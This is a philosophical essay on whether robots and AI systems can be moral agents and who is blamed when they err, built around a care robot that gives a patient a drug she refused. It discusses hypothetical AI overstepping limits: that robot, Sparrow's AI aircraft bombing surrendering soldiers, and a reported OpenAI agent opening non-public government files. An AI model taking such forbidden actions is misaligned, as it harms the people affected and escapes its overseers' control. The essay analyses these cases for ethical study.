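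Véliz's argument is easiest to challenge on her fourth capacity, moral understanding. She claims that we must have felt something to understand why pain matters, though not that we must have felt every kind of pain. Semler replies that this understanding depends less on our own experience than we suppose. For example, someone who has been sad can't claim on that basis to understand what depression means for a person who has it. A man can understand the moral significance of how a workplace treats women without sharing their experience. We also know why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

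The octopus example doesn't clearly support Semler, because we have all felt pain, and that may be why we think the octopus's pain matters. She concedes that the people in her examples lack only certain experiences, not all experience. She also concedes that her claim that moral understanding is possible without consciousness is partly speculative, since nothing that exists today has one without the other. She allows that a nonconscious agent might have a poorer grasp of what makes acts wrong, and she doesn't expect to convince people who, like Strawson, put emotions at the centre of moral responsibility.

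For these reasons she also offers a weaker conclusion, that the burden of proof lies with those who think moral agents must be conscious. They have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough to understand that causing it is wrong, and how having felt pain helps with the rest of morality. Someone who has burned her hand knows something about burns, but it is unclear how this helps her see why she shouldn't read a patient's letters. Véliz might say that we learn from pain and pleasure that anything matters at all. This is a reasonable suggestion about how humans learn, but it would have to be true of every possible agent to support her conclusion.

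Semler can fairly ask for this argument from someone who says that nothing without consciousness could be a moral agent. But a hospital that says its care robot is a moral agent has to support that claim. Semler argues that a nonconscious robot could have the four capacities, but she doesn't claim that any robot has them, and she expects that it will be difficult to build one that does.

### Guilt, sympathy and empathy

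Feelings help a nurse do her job well. A patient's cry upsets her, so she notices it. She avoids careless work because she knows how guilty she would feel. Semler agrees that feelings make moral life easier for humans in these ways, and says that an agent without them would need substitutes and might have to be more alert to other signs.

She points out that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only for their own pleasure. If some people help others simply because it is right, some moral motivation doesn't aim at a feeling. She suggests that an unfeeling agent might care less about itself than we do, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its selfish desires. But an agent with few selfish desires doesn't automatically have unselfish ones, which would have to come from something else, such as its training.

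Some philosophers think that feeling is also part of knowing what "wrong" means. According to Semler, Rodogno (2016) compares moral wrongness to the colour red. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of the light from everything she touches. She can sort objects by colour and draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people do. But Rodogno thinks she can't grasp how colours are connected with moods such as calm and tiredness, because that depends on how the colours look. Similarly, a robot without moral emotions might correctly identify which acts are wrong and still miss part of what "wrong" means.

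Semler thinks this sets the bar too high. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and even why. Even if there are some conclusions she can't draw, it would be odd to say she has no concept of red. Philosophers have long discussed Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. They disagree about whether she learns anything when she first sees red, but they generally assume she already had the concept.

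Rodogno's argument also has a gap. He says that to use the concept of moral wrongness correctly, we must "master the normative attribution of certain emotions", which seems to mean knowing when an emotion is justified. A robot might know that a patient is right to be angry when a nurse ignores her refusal, and wrong to be angry when the nurse wakes her because of a fire. Football referees can judge whether a player's anger is justified without being angry themselves. Rodogno needs a further reason to think that nobody could learn to make these judgements without having felt the emotions. He argues that emotions are necessary for our moral development, but Semler replies that an agent might learn moral concepts from examples or definitions instead.

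Other philosophers have looked for evidence in people who seem to feel less for others than most people do. Kennett (2002) argued that empathy isn't necessary for moral agency, because autistic people lack it but can deliberate about moral questions and make moral judgements. Aaltola (2014) objected that "empathy" covers two abilities. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels, and affective empathy is feeling it too. On the account she uses, autistic people have a lot of affective empathy and little cognitive empathy, while psychopaths have the reverse. She concluded that affective empathy is the kind moral agents need.

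If Aaltola's description of autistic people is correct, they aren't an example of moral agents without affective empathy, so Kennett's argument can't show that moral agency is possible without it. But the example of psychopaths doesn't establish Aaltola's conclusion either. Semler suggests that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, since they might understand what is wrong and not care. If they aren't moral agents, the reason may be something other than their lack of affective empathy, such as the trouble many of them have governing their own conduct.

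Véliz takes a different view of psychopaths. She follows Neil Levy, who argues that they don't appreciate moral reasons as moral reasons and so aren't full moral agents. She also cites evidence that the more callous psychopaths are, the better they tolerate pain, and suggests that moral agency may require a minimum sensitivity to pain and pleasure. But some third factor could make people both callous and tolerant of pain. The people studied also all feel some pain, so the finding is weak evidence about a robot that feels none.

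Both groups differ from other people in several ways, and individuals within each group vary. To isolate the role of affective empathy, philosophers would need someone who lacked it entirely but was otherwise like a typical adult, and Semler notes that no such person exists. Even that person would be conscious, so the case would be evidence about empathy but not about zombies, which lack consciousness.

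### Whose intentions?

Intentions help us tell a nurse who confused two bottles from one who chose the wrong bottle on purpose. They also let people rely on each other, because a nurse who intends to come back at ten will plan her evening around it. A list of properties for moral agency therefore loses more by leaving out intention than by leaving out guilt.

Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents, because they lack the mental states that she thinks must cause a moral action. When the care robot gives a patient a drug she has refused, there is an outward event and a moral patient suffers its effects. But Johnson thinks the robot has no "intendings to act", which in humans arise from freedom. She still counts it as a moral entity because, unlike a rock that falls on someone, it was designed by people to do things for them.

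Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, accuses Johnson of arguing in a circle by claiming that computers can't be moral agents because they can't perform moral actions, and that they can't perform moral actions because they aren't moral agents. The accusation is unfair, because she bases the second claim on computers' lack of mental states. His stronger objection is that she never shows why only actions that come from mental states like ours can be moral. He also objects that she assumes a controversial view of free will, on which free choices can't be the inevitable result of earlier causes.

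*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) makes a related argument about language models that doesn't depend on this view of free will. Keshet starts by distinguishing a mistaken person from a faulty device. If you think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, you are mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room is only faulty, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet says your thought has intrinsic intentionality, while the reading has derived intentionality.

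Keshet thinks that moral responsibility requires commitments. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend is committed to the deception and can later defend or disown it. Someone who knocks over a child during an epileptic seizure isn't committed to anything. To make a commitment, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet argues that language models meet neither condition.

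A language model calculates how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, and the system picks one, often with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet says this may look like choosing but isn't, because unpredictability doesn't make an action yours. He says the same of models that write out intermediate steps and compare several solutions before answering, because they select an answer for being likely, consistent or high-scoring and don't recognise anything as a reason for it.

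Keshet is right that randomness doesn't amount to choice, but this only removes one bad argument that language models are agents. A model that always picks the most probable word uses no randomness, and whether it has commitments depends on what produces the probabilities. We can't settle that just by describing the process in terms of words and probabilities. We could describe a nurse's promise in terms of neurons firing, without mentioning commitment, and she would still have promised. Keshet allows that physical processes might produce intrinsic intentionality, so he has to say what is missing from the processes in a language model.

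Part of Keshet's answer is that these models learn only to predict text and have no contact with what the words refer to. This is less true of a care robot, whose sensors can detect what happens to a patient after it gives her a drug. Keshet replies that models with image or sound input still rely too heavily on text and often describe things that aren't there. But these faults are a matter of degree, and engineers may be able to reduce them. His account of training also leaves out that developers train many models on scores for the models' own answers.

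His other evidence is easier to test. A model may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. Suppose the care robot tells a patient at nine that it will be back at ten, and then a man in the next room falls. If the promise was just an entry in a schedule, the robot might delete it to make room for something more urgent. Another robot might ask a nurse to look in on the patient, then return at half past ten and apologise for breaking its word. The second robot does much of what people do when they are committed to something.

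Keshet could still deny that the second robot was committed. He says that a system's behaving just as we do doesn't establish that its states mean anything to it. But he would say the same about a robot that kept every promise, so the inconsistent answers about promises were never his real objection. He would need to explain what it takes for a state to mean something to a system. If his answer is that the system must be conscious, his argument depends on the same claim as Véliz's.

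### The problem of other minds

Tollon replies to Johnson much as Floridi and Sanders would. We can't observe other people's mental states either, so if moral agents needed internal states that others could verify, humans wouldn't qualify. The journal article *Do others mind?* (2021) gives the same argument against accounts that require such states. Both works recommend judging people and machines by what they do.

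This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof of a robot's intentions but not of a nurse's. Like Floridi and Sanders's argument, though, it is about how we detect mental states, whereas Johnson requires only that the agent have them.

There is also better evidence of a nurse's intentions than of a robot's. You know from your own case that people who say "I meant to come back" have often meant to. The nurse has a brain like yours and grew up among people as you did, so it is reasonable to explain her words in the same way. A robot that uses a language model may say the same words because its training included countless people explaining what they had meant to do. Its words are therefore weaker evidence of an intention, though this doesn't show that it had none.

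Tollon's alternative is also too inclusive. He largely adopts Floridi and Sanders's criteria, and accepts that a police dog can be a moral agent if it attacks an innocent person by mistake. He says that a theory of moral agency should at least preserve the status of adult humans. But a theory should also exclude some things, and if the dog counts, it is hard to see what the hospital could learn about its robot from the theory that it couldn't learn from a record of injuries. Tollon also follows Floridi and Sanders in judging agents by what a video camera could record in thirty seconds. Such a short recording wouldn't show whether the robot came back at ten, and he admits in a footnote that this way of judging agents may be unsuitable for moral agency.

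Tollon may also give up on intentions too soon. If Semler is right that intending is more about having a plan than feeling anything, intentions are much easier to investigate than consciousness. Engineers could check whether the robot had stored an aim of returning to the patient, and whether this aim changed the route it planned for the rest of its round. If they could inspect the robot's planning program, this might tell them more about its intentions than watching a nurse would tell them about hers. It would be harder if the plan were somewhere in a language model's billions of parameters.

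### Bodies and character

Semler quotes Wallach and Vallor, who say that moral agents understand the fabric of moral life in a "holistic, integrated, and richly embodied sense". She objects that few humans understand morality so well, and that even philosophers struggle to make their moral views coherent. But having a body does help the nurse understand things that matter on the ward, such as how humiliating it can be to have a stranger wash you. A robot would have to learn this from what patients say and do, and patients may be too embarrassed to mention it.

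Sison and Redín (2021) argue in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* that machines can't be moral agents because they can't act voluntarily. For Aristotle, a voluntary act has its origin in the agent, who knows the particular facts about what he is doing. A machine can only follow an algorithm that originates with humans and fixes the machine's goal.

Another argument relies on Aristotle's distinction between production and action. Production, such as playing chess, is a limited activity with an aim outside the person doing it, and someone can be good at chess and still be a terrible person. Moral action has no such limits, because acting well or badly makes someone a better or worse person overall. On this view, a care robot that handles every refusal well is good at handling refusals, as a sharp knife is good at cutting, but this doesn't make it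 morally good.

The three chosen properties leave out character in this sense. If a nurse lies to a patient about a pill, her colleagues will wonder what else she lies about, because they take the lie to reveal something about her. A robot that only hands out drugs may have little other behavior to wonder about. But this is mainly a reason to doubt that robots with one narrow job are moral agents, and other robots could have broader jobs.

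Sison and Redín argue for the stronger conclusion that only a living being with a certain kind of biology and psychology can act voluntarily. But the definition they quote from Aristotle covers the origin of an act and the agent's knowledge, not biology. They explain that the origin has to be a desire, feeling or appetite within the agent, so they would have to show that nothing without a living body could have one. Véliz finds it plausible that sentience requires a biological body, because excitement and fear involve a racing heart and sweat, but she says only that it might.

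### Could the three properties be enough?

Autonomy, moral reasoning and responsiveness can each refer to a pattern of behaviour or to a capacity that would explain it. Whether the three are jointly sufficient for moral agency depends on which meaning is used.

| Chosen property | As behaviour | As a capacity | What the capacity presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Working without real-time human control | Acting on aims and standards of one's own | Desires or values |
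| Moral reasoning | Giving sound moral arguments | Working out what ought to be done from the facts and principles | Beliefs and moral concepts |
| Responsiveness | Changing what one does when the relevant facts change | Changing it because one treats those facts as reasons | Beliefs, desires and intentions |

If the three properties are judged only by behaviour, they aren't sufficient for the kind of moral agency the report began with, which includes acting for moral reasons. The hospital can test only a limited number of cases, so engineers could in principle store a good answer and a suitable action for each one. The robot would then pass without treating anything as a reason. Floridi and Sanders could still call it a moral agent, but in their sense of the term, a moral agent needn't be responsible for what it does.

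If the three properties are understood as capacities, it is much more plausible that they are sufficient for moral agency. But then the list no longer leaves out intention, because a robot can't act for a reason without something like beliefs, desires and intentions. The list's defenders would have to show that the robot has these, which seemed unnecessary when intention was left out. They would also have to count moral understanding as part of moral reasoning, since Semler considers that understanding necessary.

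Consciousness and feeling don't return in the same way, because philosophers disagree about whether the three capacities require them. Semler thinks that a nonconscious robot could treat a patient's pain as a reason. Véliz agrees that moral responsibility depends on responsiveness to reasons, but thinks that only sentient beings can respond to reasons. She could therefore accept the list as complete and still say that no unfeeling robot has the capacities on it. Himma takes this position about his own two capacities.

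A hospital therefore can't call its robot a moral agent just because the list of required capacities is short. Even if it tests the robot's behaviour, it still has to show that the robot has those capacities, and Véliz and Semler could watch the same tests and disagree about whether it does.

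## Can a robot that meets the short list be blamed?

Suppose the care robot has passed every test of autonomy, moral reasoning and responsiveness, but gives a lucid patient a drug she has refused. Whether it makes sense for her to blame the robot depends partly on what she wants from blaming it. People blame each other to protest, to get an explanation, to punish, or to make the wrongdoer put things right, and blaming a robot might achieve some of these aims but not others.

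### What people want from blame

If the patient tells the robot "You had no right to do that", she is protesting that nobody may treat her this way. A robot that treats facts about patients as reasons could take her protest as a reason to re-examine what it did. If the robot only behaves as though it treats those facts as reasons, her words are just another input. But the nurse and the man in the next bed hear them too, and may take refusals more seriously afterwards. So protesting to the robot can have some point even if it doesn't understand her, though she could achieve as much by complaining to the nurse.

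The robot does best when she demands an explanation. It might tell her that it took her turned head as a sign of sleepiness, and a camera log could help confirm this. Without a log, the robot may give her one of Brophy's sound confabulations. She may also want to know why the robot was alone with her at night, and why it could give her a drug without asking a nurse. The robot might be able to tell her who made these decisions, but only those people can justify them to her.

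Some aims of punishment don't require the robot to mind it. Taking the robot off the ward protects the other patients, and retraining it may help it do better next time. Punishment wouldn't deter a robot with only the three chosen properties, because the robot wouldn't fear it, as Bertolini and Episcopo objected. But blame doesn't depend on deterrence. No threat could deter a nurse who always tries to do what is right and doesn't care at all what happens to her, but her colleagues could still blame her for a careless mistake.

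Some people also think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. On this view, a robot without feelings can't get what it deserves, just as it can't feel the shame that Himma thinks censure is meant to cause. Someone who wants the robot to suffer for what it did will have to give up that wish or want a person to suffer instead.

Repair can involve an apology, compensation and better conduct. The robot may be better than a nurse at improving conduct, since engineers can copy an improvement to every other robot of the same kind. It can also apologise. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) report in *Who is responsible?* that companies and researchers are already testing apologies and explanations as ways to recover from robot errors, and that people in one experiment preferred robots that blamed themselves to robots that blamed the person or the team. But the robot has no money, so any compensation must come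 from the hospital or its insurer. A persuasive apology might even leave the patient worse off, if she then drops her complaint against the people who could pay her.

### Tigard on holding machines responsible

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) tries to show how people might hold machines responsible even though machines are not moral agents in the full sense. He relies on two competing views of responsibility. On the first, responsibility is a set of facts about the agent that others can discover. On the second, it depends on how people react to the agent and deal with it, so holding someone responsible comes before being responsible.

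Machines are more likely to count as responsible on the second view. If responsibility begins with our practices, we can ask which of those practices work on machines, and Tigard thinks some sanctions do. People can correct a machine that behaves badly, and it may learn from this, somewhat as a child does. He admits that this falls short of the robust responsibility we ascribe to natural moral agents. He also warns that such sanctions are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than the people imposing them.

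On this account, a nurse who takes the robot off night rounds until it stops missing refusals is holding it responsible. But she would also stop using an infusion pump that gave the wrong dose, and nobody would say she was holding the pump responsible. The difference depends on how the robot is corrected. If she can change its conduct by explaining what it did wrong, she is treating it much as she would treat a colleague, but if only an engineer can change it, by adjusting its settings, the correction is maintenance.

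Tigard notes that people fine corporations even though corporations are unlikely to respond as a guilty person would. But a fine reaches shareholders and managers, who mind losing money. If the hospital suspends its robot, the robot loses nothing it cares about. The hospital loses the robot's work on the night shift, so any effect the sanction has is on the hospital.

A complaints board might compromise by giving the robot a share of the blame. Some philosophers think that a person and a robot working together can form a hybrid agent, and that the robot then bears some responsibility for what they do. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partially responsible either. The board also has a practical reason to be careful, because if it assigned 30% of the blame to the robot, nobody would have to pay compensation or change how they work for that 30%.

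### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that when a robot isn't responsible for what it does, sometimes no human is either. He starts from the familiar principle that responsibility requires control and knowledge. With ordinary machines, someone usually meets both conditions. If you burn your house down while using a candle in the normal way, you are responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thinks control passes from the maker to the user through the operating manual, because the user learns from it exactly what the machine will do.

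No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. In another, a robot dog discovers that it can save battery power by galloping, and it runs into a small child. Engineers can't simply remove such errors, because these machines learn by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of these machines' actions to be responsible for them, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He thinks the only way to avoid it is to stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic.

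Matthias is right that the makers can't predict everything a learning machine will do, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. A driver who races through a village at night and hits someone is responsible, even though he didn't know whom he would hit. If the makers of the robot dog know that it will try out new ways of running in homes with small children, they know enough to limit its speed. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the adaptive lift without proper warnings.

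So unpredictability leaves a gap in responsibility mainly where the makers and the hospital have taken all reasonable care. Such cases also occur without learning machines. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a hole because of a sandstorm and the long delay in radio signals. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Learning machines could make such cases common. Treating everyone involved as a group does not always help, because, as Hakli and Mäkelä point out, there may be no group of people who together have the knowledge and control that each of them lacks.

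Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, finds a similar gap. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It does this for a reason, for example that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. We would charge a human who did this with a war crime. Sparrow thinks that we couldn't justly hold the designers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible. The machine made the decision, so it would be unfair to blame the humans for it, but punishing the machine makes no sense if it can't suffer. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because in a just war someone must be able to answer for each death, and the dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they did it.

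In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots and credits Sparrow with its fullest statement. The objection depends on Sparrow's claim that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does in pursuit of ends it chose itself. The hospital's tests don't show that the care robot chooses its own ends, so its designers and the hospital's managers can't cite those tests to argue that they can't be responsible for what it does.

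Sparrow's principle also seems too strong even for agents who choose their ends. If managers knowingly put a cruel nurse in charge of a ward, both she and the managers are responsible for what she does to the patients. Similarly, people could still be to blame for putting a robot on the ward even if it were fully autonomous.

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, want to close it by agreement, or welcome it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a book chapter, argues that the use of autonomous AI doesn't create one. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does, in return for the prestige of a high office, even if nothing else connects her to the machine's actions. This would give the person harmed someone to complain to, and it might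 work well for compensation, but it works less well for blame. If you promise to pay your brother's speeding fines, you owe money whenever he speeds, but you aren't to blame for his speeding.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because machines can relieve people of choices in which every option is bad. Suppose two patients are in agony and a nurse has to choose which to treat first. The nurse might feel guilty for years, but if a machine chose, nobody would have to feel that guilt. A lucid patient who refuses a painkiller, however, doesn't usually present anyone with a tragic choice, so a hospital that welcomed a responsibility gap there would only be excusing itself.

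By 2023, Matthias was more concerned with who has control than with the lack of it. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Blaming the machine too easily

When there is a responsibility gap, people look for someone to blame and find nobody. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, warn of the opposite danger, an "ethics sink", in which people wrongly take the machine to be a moral agent, so they blame it and don't notice the gap. The complaints board might then close the case without asking who let the robot give out drugs at night.

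Schmitz and Bryson write about government offices, where it matters that citizens can trace a decision back to someone who answers to elected politicians. An office keeps its staff to their duties partly through rewards and penalties. This works because people care, and keep caring, about their jobs, their freedom and how they spend their limited time. Engineers can easily design a program that responds to incentives, but anyone with access can just as easily make it stop responding, and can also delete what it learned from past penalties.

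This is why Schmitz and Bryson reject the penalties that Floridi and Sanders propose for misbehaving programs, such as modifying, disconnecting or deleting them. These measures may protect people, but the program has no aversion to them. The two compare these penalties to swatting a fly, which nobody would call holding the fly responsible.

They conclude that digital systems "can never be rationally treated as either legal or moral agents". This goes further than their argument allows. If the purpose of accountability is to maintain or improve society, as they assume, it makes sense to give responsible positions only to those whom penalties can influence. But the nurse who doesn't care what happens to her is a moral agent, although penalties can't influence her. Their argument gives an office good reason not to rely on a machine's sense of duty, especially since someone could change it overnight,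 but it doesn't show that no machine could act for moral reasons.

Their practical advice is sound even without this conclusion. They propose three rules:

- Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that involves AI.
- Make sure that people can check whether the system is working correctly.
- Use AI only where it doesn't undermine the office's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability.

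Without the word "just", a hospital could comply with the first rule by blaming whoever was nearest. Schmitz and Bryson cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they couldn't control. A night nurse officially supervising thirty robots would be in this position. Schmitz and Bryson therefore require the accountable person to have some real discretion as well as something to lose.

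The second rule doesn't require anyone to understand the robot's billions of parameters. A nurse can check whether the robot registered a patient's refusal by comparing its records with what the patient says. But she can do this only if the robot keeps records. Schmitz and Bryson fear that people who believe AI is bound to be unaccountable will buy systems that keep no records, which would make the belief come true.

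### Whom people blame in experiments

An ethics sink forms only if people are willing to treat machines as responsible. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 975 people in the United States, a sample representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw 13 entities from a pool of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee, a corporation and an adult human, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each entity could plan, control itself, and feel pain and pleasure. They also rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. The researchers averaged these last two ratings into a score for moral agency.

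Among the AI systems, a Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored highest for moral agency and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, scored lowest. The Tesla scored about the same as a chimpanzee, and lower than a corporation or an adult human. Participants thought ChatGPT could feel about as much pleasure and pain as a rock, but they generally gave AI systems higher scores for moral agency than for feeling. Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, received the highest ratings of any AI system for planning and self-control but a relatively low score for moral agency, so the moral agency scores did not simply follow how clever a system seemed.

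The score combines two different questions. Someone might think it would be terrible for a car to run a person over, but also think that the manufacturer would be responsible. Answers to the two questions were correlated, so combining them may not have affected the results much. The car scored lower than a corporation, which is some reassurance that people won't excuse manufacturers. But participants rated each entity separately, so we can't tell how they would divide the blame for a particular accident.

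Monroe, Dillon and Malle (2014) asked people to blame five agents for the same kinds of wrongdoing. According to Ladak and colleagues' summary, a normal human and a cyborg received the most blame, followed by an artificial intelligence in a human body, a weak-willed human and an advanced robot. Even the robot's blame rating was near the middle of the scale. Monroe and his colleagues found that blame depended strongly on whether people thought the agent could make choices, and hardly at all on whether they thought it had a soul. In another study Ladak and colleagues describe, a human, a corporation and a robot each decided to use a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. Participants blamed the robot somewhat, but less than the human or the corporation.

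The evidence on whether people blame autonomous robots more is mixed. Stedtler and Leventi review other people's experiments but present none of their own to support their main argument. In a study by Furlough and colleagues, participants blamed a robot described as non-autonomous about as much as they blamed the surroundings, and a robot described as autonomous almost as much as they blamed a human. But in a different study, people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency, whether these were humans, computers or robots. The studies may have measured different things, since a person can call a machine "responsible" for an error and mean only that it caused the error.

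Questionnaires can separate some of these meanings. Banks (2019) developed a scale of perceived moral agency that measures whether people think a machine has a sense of right and wrong and, separately, whether they think it depends on what humans have programmed it to do. A hospital could use such a scale to find out whether its patients think the robot makes its own moral decisions. If many do, the hospital has a reason to tell them clearly which manager is accountable for the robot.

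Stedtler and Leventi are more worried about the people around the robot. Many voice assistants have female voices and do work that people associate with women. Stedtler and Leventi think that when such machines make mistakes and apologise, they may strengthen the expectation that women will smooth things over, and that people may then blame women who don't. They cite evidence that how people treat robots can carry over to how they treat each other, but call for more research on whether this happens with blame. On the ward, the nurses would probably have to calm the patient and apologise for the robot, whoever was at fault.

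None of these studies can show what moral agency requires, because they measure whom people blame, and people can be wrong about this. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children, but those trials are not evidence that pigs have moral capacities. The participants also knew very little about the machines. They couldn't tell from a picture and two sentences whether a car responds to reasons.

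These findings are better evidence of what ordinary people mean by "blame" than of whether a robot can rightly be blamed. Monroe and his colleagues' results suggest that the everyday idea has more to do with choice than with souls, and philosophers who claim to describe that idea should take this into account. But even if people are content to blame an unfeeling robot, Véliz can say that they have overlooked something. Someone who agrees with Tigard that responsibility starts from our practices still has to decide which practices are fair, and a practice isn't fair just because many people follow it.

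### Who answers at present

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. In October, the company answered for this at a parliamentary hearing.

Most scientific journals similarly don't allow AI systems to be authors, according to *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026). Resnik and colleagues support this policy because someone must answer for a paper if its data turn out to be unreliable. They compare a faulty research agent to a car's fuel pump, which we repair or replace but don't blame.

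They also consider a case in which the AI has done so much of the work that no human qualifies as an author. They propose requiring the humans to contribute more from the start. Similarly, a hospital could have a nurse decide what to do whenever a patient refuses a drug. Someone would then be more likely to be answerable for the decision, but the hospital would lose some of the time it bought the robot to save.

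The Australian case shows that a company can be made to answer for what its agent did without anyone settling what kind of agent it is. It doesn't show that the agent wasn't a moral agent. Parents answer for damage done by toddlers, who aren't moral agents, but an airline may also have to answer to a parliament for a mistake by a pilot, who is one. The hearing also doesn't settle whether anyone at OpenAI was to blame, because people can explain something they couldn't have foreseen. Even if the agent were a moral agent, a parliament would have good reason to question the company, because the agent can't pay for damage or decide how the company trains the next one.
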